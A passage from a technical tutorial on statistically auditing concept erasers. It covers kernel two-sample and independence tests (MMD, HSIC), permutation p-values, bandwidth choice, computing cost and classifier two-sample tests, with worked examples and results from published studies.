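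Statistical software often offers the energy distance and distance covariance, which use distances where MMD and HSIC use similarities. Panda and colleagues describe the energy distance as equivalent to MMD, and distance covariance as equivalent to HSIC, for a suitable kernel. With three or more classes of unequal size, however, distance covariance and the multi-sample energy statistic weight the pairs of classes differently, so they can give different p-values.

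### What a linear kernel misses and a characteristic kernel adds

The linear kernel is the inner product of z and z′. Its mean embedding is the ordinary mean, so the MMD compares only the class means. HSIC with a linear kernel on Z and one-hot labels is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of Z and the class indicators. The population values of both statistics are zero exactly when Z is linearly guarded, as it is in the running example.

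Adding the feature z² raises MMD² in this example from 0 to (4 − 1)² = 9. But any finite list of powers misses some differences. Suppose Z is N(0,1) in class 0 and is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class 1. Both classes have the same mean and variance, so the kernel with features z and z² gives an MMD of zero, even though a probe that checks whether Z is exactly −1 or 1 would always identify the class.

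A characteristic kernel gives every distribution a different mean embedding, so the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Liu and Gandy list the Gaussian, Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels as characteristic. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues note that both HSIC kernels must be characteristic. The one-hot label kernel is, because its mean embedding is the list of class probabilities.

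The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an MMD² of 0.044 between N(0,1) and the coin flip, less than half the 0.094 between N(0,1) and N(0,4), where the best probe reaches only 66% accuracy. A characteristic kernel guarantees that the population value is positive whenever there is leakage, but an eraser with a larger value does not necessarily leave more for a probe to recover. Simai and colleagues similarly point out that shrinking every vector towards zero leaves the mutual information unchanged but can make HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel arbitrarily small. They therefore rescale their erased vectors to unit length before computing HSIC in training, so that the eraser cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking its output.

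### The permutation test

With either statistic, the auditor carries out the permutation test in five steps:

1. Fix the eraser, the kernel, the number of shuffles B and the level. Compute Z for the held-out examples.
2. Compute K, and then the statistic T₀ with the real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels at random and recompute the statistic. K stays the same, since only the labels move. Repeat B times to obtain T₁, …, T_B.
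4. Count the shuffles with a statistic at least as large as T₀. The p-value is (1 + count)/(B + 1).
5. Reject independence if the p-value is at most 0.05.

With four examples, an auditor can list all six ways to give two examples each label. Swapping the class names does not change HSIC, so the six assignments produce only three values, each twice: 0.117 for the real split, 0.122 when −0.5 is grouped with −2, and 0.052 when −0.5 is grouped with 2. Four of the six assignments have an HSIC of at least 0.117, so the p-value is 4/6, or 0.67.

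The test's level is exact because, if Z and C are independent and the examples are exchangeable, the real labels are one more random ordering. Without ties, T₀ is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. With B = 999, a p-value of at most 0.05 means T₀ is among the 50 largest of 1,000 values, which has probability exactly 5%. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The argument holds for any number of coordinates and any distribution of Z, but it fails if the auditor has tuned the kernel on the test labels.

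The 1 in the formula counts the real, unshuffled ordering as one of the possible orderings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that a test with randomly drawn shuffles keeps its level if the analyst includes this ordering. Without it, the p-value can be zero, a common error that *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) addresses. A p-value of zero passes any threshold, so the error matters most in large audits. In the earlier case of 96 tests, the strictest Holm threshold is 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. With 1,000 shuffles, an uncorrected p-value is zero about once in 1,001 tests under independence. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 9% instead of 5%.

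More shuffles make the p-value more stable. When the true p-value is near 0.05, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.01 with 500 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000.

A formula for the null distribution would make the permutations unnecessary, but the distribution is hard to calculate. Under independence, the difference between the two average feature lists is approximately normal and centred on zero. Its squared length is therefore approximately a sum of squared normal variables with different variances, which is a weighted sum of chi-square variables. The weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of Z, so no standard table applies. Berrett and colleagues give this dependence on unknown distributions as a reason to use permutations.

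The same theory explains why the test eventually detects any fixed dependence. Under independence, the unbiased HSIC estimate fluctuates around zero by an amount proportional to 1/n. Under dependence, it converges to a positive value, with errors of order 1/√n, while the rejection threshold keeps falling towards zero. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) examines whether the test still detects dependence when the threshold comes from shuffled labels. Xu and colleagues treat it as settled that, with a suitable kernel, the probability of rejection then tends to 1.

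This guarantee does not specify how many examples are enough. Berrett and colleagues prove that, for any valid test and any sample size, there are dependent distributions at a fixed distance from independence for which the test rejects independence barely more often than its false-alarm rate. They measure distance between the joint density and the product of the densities of Z and C, and the result requires Z or C to have infinitely many possible values. A permutation test designed for any one of these distributions would detect the dependence with a moderate sample. No single test of independence is therefore best, and the auditor has to decide which kinds of dependence matter most.

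A permutation test for HSIC should shuffle only the labels in the original data. Since HSIC is a squared MMD between real and independent pairs of Z and C, an auditor might instead shuffle the labels once to build a second sample, pool it with the real pairs, and run an ordinary two-sample permutation test. Xu and colleagues warn that this may be invalid because every representation appears in both samples, so the pooled pairs lack the exchangeability that guarantees the exact level.

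Simai and colleagues applied the test to their eraser. They used exact HSIC on held-out tweets from the DIAL data, with a Gaussian kernel for Z, a one-hot kernel for the dialect label and 500 shuffles. They repeated the test on 20 separate subsamples of each size. The task label is sentiment in one version of the data and whether the tweet mentions another user in the other.

| Data | Representation | Rejections, n = 1,000 | Rejections, n = 2,000 | Rejections, n = 5,000 |
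|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention | erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment | erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the variables were independent, we would expect about one rejection in 20 tests, and four or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The results at 2,000 tweets therefore point to remaining dependence, and those at 5,000 leave little doubt. An audit that stopped at 1,000 tweets would have missed it. The eraser still removed most of what HSIC measures, since the held-out value fell by a factor of at least 84 on the mention data and 67 on the sentiment data.

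### Computing cost

The exact statistic needs the similarity of every pair of examples. Simai and colleagues calculate that for 16,384 examples, the kernel matrix K has 2.7 × 10⁸ entries and takes about 1 GiB in single precision. For all 399,000 biographies in Bias in Bios, K would take about 640 GB, although a program can compute it piece by piece without storing it.

Shuffling adds computation. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) puts the standard test at Bn² operations if the computer stores K. If K is too large to store, the computer must recalculate every kernel value for each shuffle. For binary labels, the biased MMD² equals wᵀKw, where w has the entry 1/n₀ for each example in class 0 and −1/n₁ for each example in class 1. The auditor can put the shuffled versions of w side by side in one matrix and multiply it by K once, which is much faster on a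 graphics processor than running the shuffles one at a time.

Three other approaches reduce the amount of arithmetic itself. The table compares them for 16,384 examples in two equal classes:

| Method | Kernel or feature values to compute | Operations per shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statistic, individual shuffles | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| Exact statistic, 128 bins | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| 1,000 random frequencies | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
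| Blocks of 128 examples | 2.1 × 10⁶ | no shuffles needed |

**Bins.** Domingo-Enrich and colleagues divide each class into bins of equal size and shuffle whole bins. The test sums the kernel values for each pair of bins once, and every shuffle uses only these totals. The statistic and the level are still exact. They prove that if the classes have similar sizes, a fixed number of bins is enough for the smallest detectable difference to shrink with the sample size at the same rate as in the standard test. That difference is larger than in the standard test by a constant factor, which approaches one as the number of bins grows. When each bin is a document with a single label, this procedure is the whole-document shuffle that grouped data require anyway, so the correct test for such data also takes less computation.

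For HSIC with a label that takes many values, shuffling the bins freely would require a number of totals that grows with the fourth power of the number of bins. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues avoid this by pairing each bin in the first half of the data with one in the second half and randomly deciding whether to swap each pair's labels.

**Random Fourier features.** The Gaussian kernel is an average of cosines: k(z, z′) = E cos(ω·(z − z′)), where each coordinate of the frequency vector ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. The auditor draws D such vectors and represents each example by the D values cos(ω·z) and the D values sin(ω·z), all divided by √D. The inner product of two such lists approximates the kernel. MMD² becomes the squared distance between two averages, and HSIC becomes the sum of the squared entries of a covariance matrix. Computation time grows with nD instead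 of n².

In the running example, a frequency ω contributes (exp(−ω²/2) − exp(−2ω²))² to MMD², which is 0.222 at ω = 1 but 0.0001 at ω = 3. The average over normally distributed frequencies is again 0.094. Averaging over only a few frequencies can therefore give a misleading MMD². With 1,000 frequencies, the typical error in a single kernel value is about 0.02 or less.

A permutation test with these features still has an exact level, since the auditor draws the frequencies without looking at the labels. However, the kernel is no longer guaranteed to be characteristic. Two different distributions can agree at every frequency drawn, and the approximate MMD is then zero. This is unlikely by accident, but an eraser trained to minimise HSIC at a particular set of frequencies has been optimised towards that outcome. The auditor should therefore draw new frequencies or use the exact kernel.

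Simai and colleagues used random features for training and the exact kernel for their permutation test. To check the approximation, they also trained with exact HSIC at three batch sizes on three datasets. The difference between task accuracy and concept accuracy changed by at most 1.9 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and exact HSIC on held-out data was indistinguishable between the two training methods. At a batch size of 16,384, exact training was eight times slower and needed about 9.3 GiB of memory. These results concern training, where small errors can average out over many batches, so they do not show that an audit with few frequencies would detect a weak residual dependence.

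The auditor can also split the sample into blocks, compute the unbiased MMD² in each one, and average the results. With blocks of b examples, the number of kernel values falls from n² to nb. The average over many independent blocks is approximately normal, so a z-test can replace the shuffles, though its level is only approximate. But the test no longer compares examples in different blocks. Under independence, this increases the standard deviation of the estimate by a factor of √(n/b), which is about 11 for 128 blocks of 128 examples. A dependence must be correspondingly stronger before the test is likely to detect it.

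*A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) offers a better compromise. Its test splits the data into two halves, computes the difference in mean embeddings in each half, takes the inner product of the two differences, and divides by an estimate of the standard deviation. Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approaches a standard normal distribution. The test still needs a number of kernel values proportional to n², but it runs hundreds of times faster than the permutation test because it needs no shuffles, and it loses only a factor of about √2 in power. Its level is also exact only in the limit of large samples. The full permutation test takes seconds on an audit of a few thousand examples, so there is little reason to accept that approximation at that size.

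## Choosing the kernel and its bandwidth

With enough examples, a Gaussian kernel detects any fixed dependence between Z and C. Its bandwidth largely determines how many examples that takes. In the running example, with N(0,1) for class 0 and N(0,4) for class 1, the earlier calculation with a general bandwidth σ gives

MMD² = 1/√(1 + 2/σ²) + 1/√(1 + 8/σ²) − 2/√(1 + 5/σ²).

The table gives this value at three bandwidths. The other columns are for 100 examples per class, the unbiased estimator and a test at the 0.05 level.

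| Bandwidth σ | MMD² | Standard deviation across shuffles | Ratio | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.0050 | 3.3 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.0085 | 11 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.9 | 10% |

The test's power depends on how large MMD² is relative to its noise, not on its size alone. Multiplying the kernel by 1,000 multiplies MMD² and every shuffled value by 1,000, so the p-value stays the same. At σ = 0.1, MMD² is less than a fifth of its value at σ = 1, but the noise is also smaller, and the test still works fairly well.

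A narrow kernel loses power because most pairs of points contribute almost nothing to the test. At σ = 0.1, only about 8% of pairs lie within two bandwidths of each other, and the rest have a similarity close to zero. A very wide kernel loses power because the test compares little more than the class means, which a linear eraser has already equalised. When σ is much larger than the distances in the data, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²), and MMD² is close to the squared distance between the class means divided by σ². An overly wide bandwidth is therefore especially harmful after linear erasure. In the running example, the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ⁴, while the noise from the means shrinks only in proportion to 1/σ².

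*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations with six bandwidths and sample sizes from 200 to 2,000. Power was noticeably lower at the smallest and largest bandwidths, 0.1 and 10, but the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% at all six. A badly chosen fixed bandwidth makes an ineffective eraser more likely to pass the test, but it doesn't make the test invalid.

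### The median heuristic

The usual default for σ is the median distance between pairs of examples in the pooled sample. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) describes this as the most common practice for MMD tests. The median does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for every shuffle and the permutation test keeps its exact level. In the running example, the median distance is about 1.4, which gives a ratio of 11.5, slightly better than at σ = 1.

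The heuristic is most useful for getting the bandwidth's order of magnitude right. In 768 whitened coordinates, two examples are typically √(2 × 768) ≈ 39 apart. With σ = 1, their similarity would be about exp(−768), which is lost to rounding when added to the 1s on the diagonal of K. Every shuffle would then give the same biased MMD², and the p-value would be 1 whatever Z contained.

The theoretical support for the median heuristic mostly concerns differences between means. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) shows that power to detect such differences does not depend on the bandwidth, provided the bandwidth grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of coordinates, as the median distance does. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) finds that, for large differences in means, the median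 is almost identical to the bandwidth that maximises an estimate of power. But LEACE removes differences in means, so these results give an auditor little reason to trust the median on LEACE's output.

The heuristic fails when the classes differ on a much smaller scale than the typical distance between examples. Suppose the values in the running example lie around ten topic centres spaced 100 apart, with every topic equally common in both classes. The median distance is about 300, and at that bandwidth MMD² is less than one billionth. At σ = 1, the test can detect the difference by comparing examples that share a topic. MMD² is about 0.009, which is 19 times the noise with 1,000 examples per class.

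Representations of biographies may have this structure because they cluster by occupation. Akbari and colleagues trained a nonlinear adversary on biographies processed by earlier nonlinear erasers, and the distributions for men and women remained distinguishable within each profession.

As an extreme example, Xu and colleagues draw X and Y independently from a normal distribution, then replace the fifteenth decimal place of Y with that of X. A test using a kernel based on ordinary distances would need impractically many samples to detect the dependence. Shrinking the bandwidth to that scale would not help, because two examples in a realistic sample would almost never be close enough to count as similar. A kernel that first extracts the fifteenth digit would make the dependence obvious. They also found that the median heuristic struggled in a simpler problem once they added enough noise coordinates.

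### Tests that combine bandwidths

An auditor who does not know the relevant scale can test several bandwidths together. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) describes MMDAgg, which rejects independence if the statistic for any kernel exceeds its adjusted cut-off. The program computes the statistic at every bandwidth for each shuffle, then tightens all the cut-offs together until no more than 5% of shuffles exceed any of them. Neighbouring bandwidths give similar results, so this adjustment is less strict than dividing 0.05 by the number of bandwidths.

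HSICAgg applies the same idea to HSIC. With a continuous label, it can combine different bandwidths for the label as well as for Z.

The main advantage of these tests is that they use every example for testing and need no training. MMDAgg can also provably detect differences between the classes almost as small as the best test designed for their smoothness could, without knowing how smooth they are.

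Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, merge the kernels into one statistic instead:

FUSE = (1/λ) log[average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²ₖ/Nₖ)].

Here Nₖ is the square root of the average squared kernel value over all pairs of different examples, as *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) sets out. It does not depend on the labels, so it stays the same when they are shuffled. For the three bandwidths in the table, the normalised values are 0.089, 0.166 and 0.0006. With λ = 100, FUSE is 0.155, slightly below the largest. The formula is a soft maximum, which stays close to the largest value but also depends on the others. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) warns that a plain maximum would rise as the analyst added kernels, even irrelevant ones, which could reduce the test's power.

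The set of bandwidths still matters. MMD-FUSE uses ten bandwidths each for Gaussian kernels and Laplace kernels, which replace the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) reports that combining kernels can improve power significantly, in experiments that included Gaussian kernels at one, two and four times the median distance. All three bandwidths would be far too wide in the example with ten topics. An auditor looking for leakage within clusters should include bandwidths well below the median, such as the typical distance between near neighbours.

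### Learning the kernel from part of the data

Combining bandwidths can't help when no Gaussian kernel suits the problem. A Gaussian kernel treats a given distance in the same way everywhere and in every direction, but the differences between the classes may vary from one region to another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, therefore train a neural network φ to extract features and use the kernel

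k(z, z′) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(z), φ(z′)) + ε] · q(z, z′),

where κ and q are Gaussian kernels and ε is between 0 and 1. The ε term keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network learns poor features.

The auditor splits the held-out data in two, trains the kernel on one half and runs the permutation test on the other. The training objective comes from an approximate formula for the power with n examples in each class:

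power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/s − r/(√n · s)).

Here s/√n is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate of MMD² when the classes differ, and r is the rejection threshold for n times that estimate. As n grows, the first term dominates. Liu and colleagues therefore maximise an estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio, J = MMD²/s. Xu and colleagues use the corresponding ratio for HSIC.

J is a less reliable guide in small samples because it ignores the threshold. In the running example, J is 0.25, 0.29 and 0.27 at bandwidths 0.1, 1 and 10, but the power with 100 examples per class ranges from about 10% to 99%. The wide kernel needs more data to reach high power. The threshold is hard to estimate, which makes it difficult to include in the objective. When Xu and colleagues included it for HSIC, it made little difference on simple problems and reduced power on harder ones.

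Liu and colleagues compared their deep kernel with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they trained the same way, and with a test based on a classifier's accuracy. The table shows how often each test rejected the null hypothesis that the two samples came from the same distribution.

| Samples compared | Size of each sample | Gaussian kernel | Classifier accuracy | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
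| Particle collisions with and without a Higgs boson | 3,000 | 0.376 | 0.257 | 0.403 |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 400 | 0.363 | 0.646 | 0.996 |
| Original and newly collected CIFAR-10 test images | 1,031 | 0.316 | 0.452 | 0.744 |

The deep kernel's advantage was large for images and small for the collision data, which had only four coordinates. Power also depended on the training objective. Across four datasets, average power was 0.761 for deep kernels trained to maximise J, 0.646 for those trained to maximise MMD itself, and 0.597 for those trained as classifiers. None of these experiments used erased representations, so the size of the gain in an audit is uncertain.

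Using some of the data for training leaves less for the final test. Xu and colleagues compared learned kernels with the median heuristic and HSICAgg, giving each method the same total amount of data. The methods that used all of it for testing beat some of the learned kernels on small datasets, but the learned kernels did better on large ones. On one hard problem, detecting how simulated cells in a rat's brain respond to the direction of its head, Gaussian kernels performed poorly even with trained bandwidths.

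With only a few hundred examples of the rarer class, an aggregated test is the safer choice. With many thousands, there is a good case for also running a test with a learned kernel and correcting for multiple testing. The learned kernel's training and test sets need not be equal in size. Liu and colleagues' theory suggests that the training set should grow more slowly than the full dataset, roughly as the dataset's size to the power 3/4.

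When a concept is rare, an auditor should also keep the extra examples of the common class. In experiments with learned kernels, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) finds that using all the examples gives more power than trimming the larger sample to match the smaller.

### Choosing a kernel on the test data

Suppose an auditor tries ten bandwidths on the test data and reports the smallest p-value. If the ten p-values were independent, at least one would fall below 0.05 in 40% of audits of a perfect eraser. In practice they are correlated, so the false-alarm rate would be between 5% and 40%.

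A neural network makes the problem much worse. A large enough network can memorise 200 random labels and map the examples to two tight clusters, one for each label. The original labels then match the clusters perfectly and no shuffled labels match nearly as well, so the p-value is as small as possible even though Z and C are independent. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that choosing a kernel on the test data in this way leads to rejecting the null hypothesis "far too often".

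The permutation test loses its exact level here because the auditor has fitted the kernel to the real labels but not to the shuffled ones. Repeating the whole selection for every shuffle restores the exact level. This takes little compute when the choice is among ten fixed bandwidths, but for a neural network kernel it would mean training hundreds of networks.

*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) selects a kernel or a combination of kernels from a list fixed in advance, and corrects the test's threshold for that selection. It reports higher power than data splitting at the same significance level. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) describes tests that learn their features from separate, auxiliary data.

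### Testing with the eraser's own kernel

Some erasers, including those of Akbari and colleagues and of Simai and colleagues, were trained to reduce HSIC itself. A small HSIC on new data with the same kernel shows that the training generalised, but it gives much less evidence about dependence that this kernel barely detects.

Suppose Z has a bell-shaped distribution overall, but the two classes are concentrated in alternating stripes. Class 0 has density p(z)(1 + cos 10z) and class 1 has density p(z)(1 − cos 10z), where p is the standard normal density. The best probe is right about 82% of the time. With σ = 1, MMD² is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ because the kernel averages over several stripes at once, but with σ = 0.1 it is 0.086. Minimising HSIC at σ = 1 would give an eraser almost no training signal to remove the stripes, and an auditor who tested at the same bandwidth would almost certainly miss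 them.

A rejection with the eraser's own kernel is still strong evidence of leakage, because the eraser was trained to prevent that result. Simai and colleagues report such rejections on the tweet data. A non-rejection is much weaker evidence of successful erasure, so the auditor should also test with kernels that were not used to train the eraser, such as Laplace kernels, kernels with much narrower bandwidths, or a deep kernel trained on the erased vectors.

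An early experiment showed that erasing a concept using one kernel can do little to stop classifiers that use another kernel from predicting it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector, labeled as male-biased or female-biased. Their method approximates a kernel's features with 1,024 numbers, then finds the direction whose removal best prevents a linear classifier from predicting gender. The result is a list of kernel features rather than a word vector, so they trained a neural network to produce word vectors with approximately those features. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy after erasure.

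| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Same type of kernel, different settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

Changing only the kernel's settings was enough to recover gender almost completely. Mixtures of several kernels did not protect against the neural network either. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that no single kernel they tried captured all the information about gender. In the published version, *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, they say it is therefore hard to protect against all nonlinear adversaries at once.

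Akbari and colleagues argue that the method had a more basic flaw. It protects only against linear classifiers in one kernel's feature space, so a classifier that combines those features nonlinearly can still succeed. Equal mean embeddings under a characteristic kernel do imply independence, but this result applies to the kernel features of actual vectors. After the projection, the features generally no longer correspond to any vector, and the network that maps them back is only approximate. Akbari and colleagues' eraser, Obliviator, avoids this problem by computing HSIC on the vectors that its encoder produces. The 2022 results are therefore evidence against projection in a kernel's feature space, but they do not show that every eraser trained with a kernel will fail the same way.

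### What other classifiers recovered after MMD-B-Fair

Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, used the power of an MMD test as a training objective. They trained a network to produce representations on which the test has little power to distinguish two groups, such as men and women, but high power to distinguish the classes of a target task. They also trained the representations to predict the target label.

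Minimising power is harder than maximising it, because the rejection threshold matters when power is low. If the formula for power leaves out the threshold, its value cannot fall below 50% when MMD² is positive or zero. Estimating the threshold by shuffling did not solve the problem, since training then rarely brought the estimated power below about 50%. Deka and Sutherland therefore used the formula for a test that averages MMD² over b separate blocks of data:

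power ≈ Φ(√b · MMD²/s_B − 1.645),

where s_B is the standard deviation of the estimate within one block. This formula gives 5% when MMD² is zero, as it should. They evaluated it over a grid of Gaussian bandwidths so that the network could not hide group information at a scale that a single kernel would miss.

They then trained neural-network classifiers to recover the hidden attribute in three datasets: gender in census records, race in criminal records, and age in health-insurance records. With a strong enough penalty during training, these classifiers did no better than guessing the majority class, which gives 50%, 66% and 76% accuracy respectively. Classifiers trained on representations from two earlier methods, LAFTR and FCRL, reached 100%.

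This is much better protection than in the GloVe study, but the tasks were different. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to preserve everything about a word except gender, and the similarities between words barely changed. Deka and Sutherland's representations were trained mainly for one target label and could discard much more. Also, a classifier that only matches the base rate doesn't establish independence. Deka and Sutherland also ran an MMD test with a newly learned kernel on 64 examples at a time, and concluded that such tests are far more sensitive to leakage than classification accuracy is.

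### Kernels for ordinal and continuous labels

The choice of label kernel makes no difference for a binary concept, but it can for a concept with ordered values. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues consider erasing concepts that are continuous or vector-valued in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. The one-hot kernel does not work for a continuous label such as exact age. If no two people have the same age, L is the identity matrix, which shuffling leaves unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same HSIC and the p-value is always 1.

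For an ordinal label, such as a rating from 1 to 10, the one-hot kernel is valid but ignores the order. Suppose all ten ratings are equally common, the average of one coordinate of Z rises steadily with the rating, and the test uses a linear kernel on that coordinate. With a linear label kernel, l(c, c′) = cc′ with the ratings centred on their mean, the test is sensitive only to a straight-line trend, whereas with the one-hot kernel it is sensitive to any pattern among the ten averages. At a sample size where the linear label kernel detects the trend 80% of the time, the one-hot kernel detects it only about 45% of the time.

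The linear label kernel can also miss dependence completely. Its HSIC can be zero if the lowest and highest ratings shift Z in the same direction by the same amount. A Gaussian kernel on the rating is a good compromise, since it treats nearby ratings as similar but can still detect any pattern of dependence when Z also has a characteristic kernel. Xu and colleagues used one to test whether the residual sugar in wine depends on its quality rating. The label then needs its own bandwidth, and the auditor can either choose one with the median heuristic or combine several.

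### Scaling Z before the test

Any reversible rescaling of Z leaves independence unchanged, but it can greatly change the power of a test that uses a Gaussian kernel. Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for about 93% of the average squared distance between examples, so a test with the median bandwidth is largely insensitive to the rest. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all of them equal weight in the distance.

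Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates. After LEACE erases a binary concept, however, the vectors have no variance in one direction, and whitening would magnify any rounding error there. The auditor should drop that direction before whitening.

The scaling constants should come from the fitting data or from the pooled test sample without its labels. If the auditor scaled each class by its own standard deviation, the N(0,1) and N(0,4) classes in the running example would become identical.

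Scaling every vector to unit length is riskier because it cannot be reversed. In one dimension, it leaves only the sign of Z. In the running example, both classes are positive half the time, so the test would find nothing even though a probe on the original values reaches 66% accuracy. Simai and colleagues have good reason to use unit-length vectors in training, but if the recipients will get vectors of varying length, the auditor should test them with their lengths intact.

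## Classifier two-sample tests

A kernel test compares the classes using features that the auditor chooses in advance or learns from part of the data. A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) tests more directly whether a trained model can predict C from Z. Most papers on erasure already report probe accuracies, and an auditor can turn such a probe into a test by keeping the training and test data separate and comparing the probe's test accuracy with what chance alone would produce.

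Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the procedure for two samples of equal size. In an audit it has five steps:

1. Apply the fixed eraser to new examples and label each output with its class.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict C from Z.
4. Count its correct predictions on the test part.
5. Compute the probability of a count at least that high if Z and C were independent.

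Under independence, each prediction is right with probability 1/2, so the number of correct predictions among n test examples has a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. With 2,000 test examples, the mean is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 22. The auditor rejects independence at the 0.05 level if the classifier gets at least 1,038 right, or 51.9%.

The auditor can also run a permutation test by keeping the classifier's predictions, shuffling the test labels and recounting the correct predictions. Thousands of shuffles take little time because the classifier does not have to be retrained. Shuffling whole groups also handles grouped data, for which the binomial calculation would be wrong.

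Both versions keep their level however bad the classifier is, provided the test part was not used to build it. The auditor may try any number of architectures and settings on the training part, including by cross-validation. Stopping the training when test accuracy peaks violates this condition. Pooling the counts from five-fold cross-validation and treating them as binomial also violates it, because each example is then used for both training and testing. An auditor who wants to use cross-validated accuracy as the statistic has to repeat the whole cross-validation for every shuffle.

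### Unbalanced and multi-class labels

If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a probe that always guesses that class is right 90% of the time. Compared with a baseline of 50%, this looks like a large leak even when the eraser is perfect. A baseline of 90% removes the false alarm but can hide a large leak. Suppose that in the running example the N(0,1) class makes up 10% of the data and the N(0,4) class makes up the rest. The rare class's density is at most twice that of the common class, at z = 0, but the common class is nine times as frequent. The best possible probe therefore always guesses the common class and scores 90%, although the total variation distance between the two classes is still 0.32.

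Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within the two classes, solves the problem. A constant guess scores 50% whatever the class shares, and the best probe in this example scores 66% again. The auditor should also weight the training examples so that both classes count equally, or the classifier will learn to ignore the rare one. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, used this combination to compare physics data with a larger reference sample. Power improved when the reference sample was five times the size of the other, but they expected no significant gain beyond that. The reason is the variance of balanced accuracy, which under independence is (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)/16 for a classifier that predicts each class equally often. Making n₀ five times n₁ reduces the sum in brackets from 2/n₁ to 1.2/n₁, and even unlimited data from the common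 class can't bring it below 1/n₁. A permutation test supplies the null distribution, since the binomial one no longer applies.

For k classes, *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines the null hypothesis as all k distributions being the same and the alternative as at least two differing. The average of the within-class accuracies is then 1/k under independence, or 20% for five age bands. If only one of ten groups differs, the other nine dilute the signal, and testing each group against the rest with Holm's correction may work better. For a continuous label such as exact age, the auditor can train a regression model and use the correlation between predicted and true ages on the test part, again with a permutation null.

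### How many test examples a given accuracy requires

Let the classifier's true accuracy be 1/2 + ε. For balanced classes, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the approximate power of the test with n test examples:

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2)/√(1/4 − ε²)),

where z is 1.645 at the 0.05 level. Power of 80% requires the expression in brackets to be 0.842, so

n ≈ ((0.822 + 0.842·√(1/4 − ε²))/ε)².

For a true accuracy of 55%, the required number of test examples is (1.241/0.05)², or about 620. Detecting an accuracy of 52% takes about 3,900, and 51% takes about 15,500. Halving the excess over chance roughly quadruples the number. These figures exclude training data. If one class makes up a share p of the examples, detecting the same balanced accuracy takes about 1/(4p(1 − p)) times as many. With a 10% class, detecting a balanced accuracy of 52% takes about 10,700 test examples, including about 1,070 from the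 rare class.

The formula uses the accuracy of the trained classifier, which is usually below the best possible accuracy. Training on more data raises ε but leaves a smaller n for the test. Suppose an auditor has 4,000 examples, and the classifier would reach 51.5% accuracy after training on 1,000 of them, 52% after 2,000 and 52.3% after 3,000. Testing on the remaining examples would then give a power of 50%, 56% and 42%. An even split is a reasonable default, but a simple classifier that learns quickly can leave more data for the test, and a flexible one may need more for training.

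Splitting the data reduces power noticeably in small samples. In the running example with 100 examples per class, the MMD test with σ = 1 has a power of 99%. A classifier test that trains on half of these examples has at most 94%, even if training finds the ideal rule. Grosso and colleagues measured this loss in their own method, which normally trains and evaluates on the same data. It corrects for overfitting by retraining on many datasets simulated under the null hypothesis. When they split the data in half instead, power fell to about the level they got by discarding half of it. An auditor could avoid the split by retraining the classifier for every shuffle of the labels, if the classifier takes as little compute to train as logistic regression.

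### Testing the scores instead of counting correct answers

Accuracy treats a predicted probability of 0.51 for class 1 the same as one of 0.99, so it ignores some of the information in the classifier's scores. The simplest alternative statistic is the difference between the classes' average scores. Another is the AUROC, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

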